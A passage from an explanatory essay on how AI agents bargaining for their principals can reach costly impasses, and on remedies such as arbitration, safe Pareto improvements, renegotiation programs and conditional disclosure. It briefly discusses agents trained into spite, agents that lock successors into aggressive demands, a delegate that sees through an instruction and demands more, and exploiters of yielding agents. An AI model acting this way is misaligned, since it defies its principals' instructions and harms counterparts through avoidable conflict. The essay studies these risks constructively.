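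The bargainers can't settle the disagreement by using one of the rules to choose among the three divisions. Nash's rule selects the division with the largest product of the bargainers' gains, which is Nash's own. The egalitarian rule selects the division that gives the most to whoever gains less, which is the egalitarian one.

They might avoid the argument by choosing a rule before they know which of them will have the better-paid work. If their chances are equal, each can expect an average of $48 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, $45 under Nash's and $40 under the egalitarian one. If both care only about the average, they will rank the rules in the same order and have no reason to disagree about which to use.

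This works because they don't know their positions, not simply because they choose early. If Ann has a 75 per cent chance of getting the better-paid work, she averages $60 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and $40 under the egalitarian one, while Ben averages $36 and $40, so they again want different rules. They could also disagree if one of them worries more about a bad result, since the egalitarian solution guarantees $40 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can pay as little as $24. The remedy also requires whoever ends up in the weaker position to obey the rule.

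A similar argument may apply to AI developers. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (stefan.torges, 2021) claims that developers are better able to coordinate on a solution than the more far-sighted systems that will succeed theirs, though success isn't guaranteed. Developers may be better able to do so because they know less about whose system will have the advantage.

### Coins and mediators

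A coin toss spares the parties from choosing a rule, but both have to want the toss. In the game where each can demand only $40 or $60, tossing a coin to assign the two demands gives each party $50 on average. If Ann thinks the chance that Ben will ask for $40 is above five in six, she expects more than $50 from asking for $60. Ben may be just as confident about her. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe the same obstacle in Chicken, where each driver may expect the other to swerve. They add that drivers may claim to expect this even if they don't, because the claim signals that they intend to keep going.

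A coin toss may also need enforcement. In Clifton's example, two countries draw lots for a holy site they can't divide. The loser has no reason to give up the site rather than fight for it unless it has already committed to honour the result.

A mediator can suggest a deal but can't impose it. If a mediator suggests that Ann and Ben take 60 hours each, each knows the other has heard the same suggestion, which may be enough to make it a focal point. The suggestion won't help if Ann has already bound herself to demand 72. A mediator who hears each side's limit in confidence can't ensure that every worthwhile sale happens either, because the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to mediation.

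### Making it less attractive to hold out

If Ann and Ben reach an impasse because each is trying to get the larger share, a suggestion may not be enough. The remedies here change what a party can win by holding out or what it loses if holding out fails.

Restricting binding commitments is one option, and Hammond and colleagues list it among directions for research. In the earlier example where attempts to commit succeed half the time, Ann and Ben each end up worse off when both try, so both would vote for a ban. But the ban has to cover both of them, because either would gain by being the only one still able to commit.

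A ban on every kind of commitment would go too far, because the two countries couldn't promise to honour their draw and the parties in the prisoner's dilemma couldn't bind themselves to keep their word. A narrower ban would apply only to unconditional demands and allow commitments that take effect when the other side makes a matching one. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise wants cooperative commitments to develop faster than other kinds. The details matter because, as Clifton warns, making commitments slightly more credible could encourage more threats and increase the total damage.

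Side payments can help when the parties can't usefully divide the thing itself. If Ann could pay Ben, she could use the machine for all 120 hours, earn $120 and give him $41. She would keep $79, so both would do better than under any of the three bargaining solutions. But they would have to agree on the size of the payment, and because payments let them divide the $120 however they like, they would face the same problem as in the $100 game.

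Improving the disagreement payoffs makes each impasse less harmful, but it can also make impasses more common. Suppose Ann and Ben each get $20 instead of nothing when their demands clash. In the equilibrium where both randomise between $40 and $60, each now asks for $60 half the time instead of a third of the time, so they clash in 25 per cent of negotiations instead of 11 per cent. Each still averages $40, because the low demand still yields only $40 and the more frequent clashes cancel the benefit of the $20.

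### Splitting the difference or picking a side

An arbitrator, unlike a mediator, can impose a division. If Ann and Ben have agreed to arbitration, they can't lose the $100 by making incompatible demands. How they behave before the decision depends on how the arbitrator makes it.

If the arbitrator splits the difference between the two sides' demands, every dollar Ann adds to her demand raises her award by 50 cents, whatever Ben asks for. Both therefore demand $100 and get $50 each. Neither wants to concede anything in earlier talks, because a concession that becomes the new starting point lowers the award of the side that made it.

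Now suppose the arbitrator must choose one side's final offer unchanged, and picks the one closer to what seems fair. The parties don't know what share the arbitrator considers fair for Ann, but they think it is equally likely to be any amount from $30 to $70. The table shows Ann's average award when Ben's final offer gives her $30.

| Ann asks for | Arbitrator splits the difference | Arbitrator picks one final offer |
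|---|---|---|
| $50 | $40 | $45 |
| $70 | $50 | $50 |
| $100 | $65 | $38.75 |

Ann gains by asking for the full $100 if the arbitrator splits the difference. If the arbitrator must choose one of the two offers instead, she does best by asking for $70, because the arbitrator would usually choose Ben's offer over a demand for $100.

The final offers are still $40 apart, though. If Ann asked for $71 instead of $70, she would gain 50 cents on average, because the arbitrator picks her offer half the time, but lose 50 cents because the arbitrator would be less likely to pick it. In this example, the gap between the offers equals the range of the parties' uncertainty, so a more predictable arbitrator would bring the offers closer together. If both parties knew that the arbitrator's idea of Ann's fair share lay between $45 and $55, each would ask for $55, and the offers would be $10 apart.

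The arbitrator's choice between two offers is also a gamble, since Ann ends up with either $70 or $30. This gives parties who dislike risk a reason to settle at $50 beforehand. They don't have that reason when the arbitrator is certain to split the difference.

Either kind of arbitration is safe only if a deal is worthwhile. If a seller valued a bicycle at $60 and a buyer valued it at $40, an arbitrator who forced a sale would destroy $20 of value.

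### Agents that want less conflict

A principal could also try to build a more conciliatory agent. In the game with demands of $40 and $60, an agent that always asks for $40 never causes an impasse and earns $40, the same as its average in the randomising equilibrium. A counterpart that expects this demand can ask for $60 and get it.

Some training methods could instead encourage spite. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for finishing ahead of its opponent. A 40–60 split leaves the agent $20 behind, but an impasse leaves the two level, so the agent would rather have nothing than accept $40. Clifton suggests identifying training environments that encourage this kind of spite and removing them where doing so doesn't make the agents less competitive. An agent could also learn to prefer conflict from data about people who behaved more aggressively than they would have wanted to on reflection.

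### Safe Pareto improvements

The parties can make an impasse less destructive instead of trying to prevent it. In the earlier example, giving each side $20 after a clash did not help because the parties knew about the money and took more risks. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this by having delegates bargain as if an impasse were still as bad as before.

Suppose Ann and Ben each send a delegate, who can demand $40 or $60. If both delegates demand $60, the principals lose the $100 and also end up in a lawsuit that costs each of them $20. They can change this as follows:

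1. Ann and Ben agree that there will be no lawsuit after an impasse.
2. Each instructs their delegate to bargain as if an impasse would still cost $20, for instance by cutting the delegate's pay after an impasse as much as a lawsuit would have done.
3. Each instruction takes effect only if the other principal gives the same one.
4. The delegates make the demands they would have made anyway.
5. If the demands clash, Ann and Ben get nothing, but neither loses $20.

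The table compares this with simply abolishing the lawsuit. It assumes that the delegates play the equilibrium in which both randomise.

| | Chance of an impasse | Cost of an impasse to each principal | Average payoff for each principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit after an impasse | 6.25% | $20 | $40 |
| No lawsuit, and delegates adjust | 11.1% | $0 | $40 |
| No lawsuit, but delegates bargain as before | 6.25% | $0 | $41.25 |

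The delegates fail as often as they did before, but each principal is $20 better off when they do and no worse off when they don't. This is true at any failure rate, so the principals don't need to know the rate.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example of two countries that both want a desert containing oil. Each can send an army, and if both armies claim the desert, the resulting war gives each country a payoff of −3. The two parliaments can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of unarmed claims as if it were worth −3, though it is actually worth 1 to each country. If the representatives play the only symmetric equilibrium, they clash one time in 16 under either arrangement, but each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

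The instructions have to depend on each other. If one country left its army at home while the other didn't, the armed country would get 5 and the unarmed one would lose 5.

Sometimes one principal can make the improvement alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource. One is tempted to steal it, so the other guards it, which makes both robots less efficient. The first robot's principal can order it not to steal, which makes guarding unnecessary. The principal also adjusts its goals so that the two robots still choose between their projects as they would have before.

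### What the delegates must do

The argument rests on two main assumptions about the delegates. First, they never choose an option if another would be better whatever the other side does, and removing the worse option doesn't change how they play. Second, they treat two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options or the scale of the payoffs. Each principal must also be able to see the other's instructions, and the delegates must follow their instructions. In the journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the delegates have no conflicting interests of their own.

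The assumption that delegates treat equivalent games alike is reasonable for an ideal bargainer but doubtful for current language models. In Shah and colleagues' house sales, for example, a description of the house was enough to change GPT-4.1-mini's prices. A delegate might also realise that the lawsuit is imaginary and demand more. Cutting its pay would prevent this only if the delegate cares about pay.

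Finding an improvement can also be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under their assumptions, deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

Research since 2025 has explored other uses of the idea. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the idea to an outsider who chooses which game two other parties will play. The outsider can sometimes tell that one game will turn out better than another without predicting how the parties will play either game.

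Sauerberg and Oesterheld let principals pay each other, destroy some of their own gains or trade with an outsider. Trading with an outsider can produce an improvement even when side payments alone can't. In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9, and every other outcome gives the two drivers a total of 6. The drivers can agree to write down their choices instead of acting on them. If both write "dare", they choose an outcome worth 6 instead of crashing and pay 24 to an outsider, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash.

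Daring is just as dangerous as before, so the drivers have no reason to dare more often. But the outsider will pay in advance for the chance of receiving 24. If each driver independently dares one time in six, that chance is worth two-thirds, and the drivers can share the payment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld require several conditions, including that the outsider can't influence the game and that the drivers learn nothing about each other from the price.

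They also tested their methods on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine options per player. Adding side payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable. But because the payments can also move money from one party to the other, they tended to make it harder to choose among the improvements.

### Renegotiation between programs

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that principals can't estimate how their delegates will play. A principal who can estimate this may object that an improvement weakens its bargaining position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses this objection for parties that submit programs able to read each other's code.

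In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting between their principals in one of three time slots. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, neither principal gets anything. Each principal may be so confident that the other will give way that both assistants insist on their own principal's favourite slot.

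A renegotiation program starts with the demand it would have made anyway. It then checks whether the two original demands would waste part of the surplus, provided the other program can also renegotiate. If they would, and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they keep their original demands. Here they could both propose slot 3, so each principal would get 1 instead of nothing.

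A principal loses nothing by using such a program if others don't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. But the two programs must propose the same improvement, and each principal may prefer a different one. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program accept a set of improvements, and that set can depend on the other program. Under further assumptions about what the parties believe, each party has reason to accept enough fallback outcomes that both get at least as much as in their own least favourite efficient deal.

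In the meeting example, this guarantees each principal a payoff of 1, because a program can offer a fallback that gives the other side no more than a full concession would have. The other side therefore has no incentive to bargain harder to get the fallback.

The guarantee's value depends on which deals are possible. If the only efficient splits of the $100 were 60–40 and 40–60, each party would get at least $40. But when every split is possible, Ann and Ben would each get $0 in their least favourite efficient deal. The guarantee would save them the $20 cost of a lawsuit but might not recover any of the $100. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the parties can't always be guaranteed more than this minimum.

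The Center on Long-Term Risk has since identified a weakness in the 2024 algorithm. The fallback is available to any program of the right type, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. The Center thinks making the offer conditional would fix this but has not confirmed it formally.

The fallback could also lead agents to raise their original demands. In one of the Center's examples, an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart takes part in the improvement, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known the counterpart wouldn't take part. Researchers don't yet agree on whether a counterpart should object to this. If many agents raised their demands in this way, they would reach more impasses with parties that have no fallback, and those impasses would do as much harm as before.

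The timing of a remedy could therefore matter. An AI might adopt a surrogate goal, meaning it comes to dislike some harmless event as much as a real loss, so that others can threaten the harmless event instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, this arguably works only if the AI adopts the goal before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that has already set its demands may have set them too high because it expected no real harm.

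### Conditional commitment and disclosure

Agents that can inspect each other can also use conditional commitments. If each party in the prisoner's dilemma commits to keep its promise only if the other does, neither can gain by breaking it, because the other would then break its own.

DiGiovanni and Clifton apply the same logic to private information. Each agent has a device that discloses that agent's private information only if the other agent's device would disclose in return and the other agent has committed to cooperate.

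Suppose Ann values her bicycle at $40, Ben values it at $60, and neither knows the other's value. If Ann told Ben her value, he could offer $41. With the devices, both commit to a price halfway between their values before revealing them, so they trade at $50. They avoid the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit because the devices verify the values, so neither can misstate theirs.

The condition can also protect secrets that have nothing to do with the deal. In one of Clifton's examples, a country can't prove its military strength without exposing secret technology. It could disclose both if its rival committed not to misuse what it learned. The two could then replace a war with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would have.

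Once the problem of hidden values is solved, the agents still have to settle on the same equilibrium for dividing a known sum. If Ann's device accepts only a price of $55 and Ben's accepts only $45, neither discloses anything and they lose the $20 surplus.

The devices may also be hard to build. Clifton notes that an agent could fall behind its rivals while it designs a more transparent successor, and that some agents may be too complex for others to verify. He suggests that agents could commit in advance to a second round of bargaining if their first demands are incompatible, and to a third if the second also fails. Each round gives them another chance to agree, but they could also hold out again.

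### A faster way to commit

A remedy aimed at the wrong cause can do harm. Suppose Ann's and Ben's agents write their demands in separate rooms. The agents nearly always ask for $50 each, but their demands clash one time in 20. Ann and Ben blame a lack of communication and let the agents send each other binding messages.

An agent that commits to $60 before the other acts gets $60, and the other takes $40. But messages take time to arrive, so if both agents try to commit, 15 per cent of the time they both do so before either message arrives, and both get nothing. Otherwise each is equally likely to be first.

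| | Ben's agent doesn't try to commit | Ben's agent tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's agent doesn't try to commit** | 47.50, 47.50 | 40, 60 |
| **Ann's agent tries to commit** | 60, 40 | 42.50, 42.50 |

Each agent does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does. The impasse rate therefore rises from 5 to 15 per cent, and both principals lose money on average. The same messages would have kept the two drivers on the narrow road from crashing.

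The Center on Long-Term Risk's warning about incompatible commitments depends on the same kind of delay. Two AIs could each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of the surplus before either had verified the other's commitment.

Faster messages would prevent some clashes, but they would also reward whichever agent committed first. A better design would bind the agents only to terms that both have signed. They could still argue about the terms, but neither could gain an advantage by signing early.

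### A yielding agent meets an exploiter

The opposite mistake is to blame every impasse on stubbornness. Suppose Ben's principal makes his agent accept any offer of $10 or more. The agent always reaches a deal with a partner that leaves it at least that much, so its deal rate looks excellent. But a partner that knows this will demand $90. Norm-adaptive agents can be exploited in the same way by a partner that accepts only the principle that favours it.

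Yielding agents can even lead to more impasses if developers respond to them. Suppose two yielding agents split $100 evenly, a tough agent gets $90 of it when facing a yielding one, and two tough agents get nothing. Tough agents earn more than yielding ones whenever more than a fifth of all agents yield. If everyone starts with yielding agents and developers keep switching to whichever type earns more, the population will settle at one yielding agent for every four tough ones. If agents meet at random, 64 per cent of their negotiations will then end in an impasse.

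Ben's agent could instead accept unequal demands only some of the time. If it considers $50 fair and Ann's agent demands $60, it could agree slightly less than five times in six, which would leave Ann's agent with an average of just under $50. If Ann's agent demanded $90, it would agree slightly less than five times in nine, with the same result. This is one way to approach bargaining between agents with different standards of fairness, a problem for which Clifton mentions a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. An exploiter that knows the policy gains nothing by demanding more than $50, while a counterpart that sincerely believes it deserves $60 will still get a deal most of the time. The policy leads to an occasional impasse, which Ben's agent has to accept deliberately.
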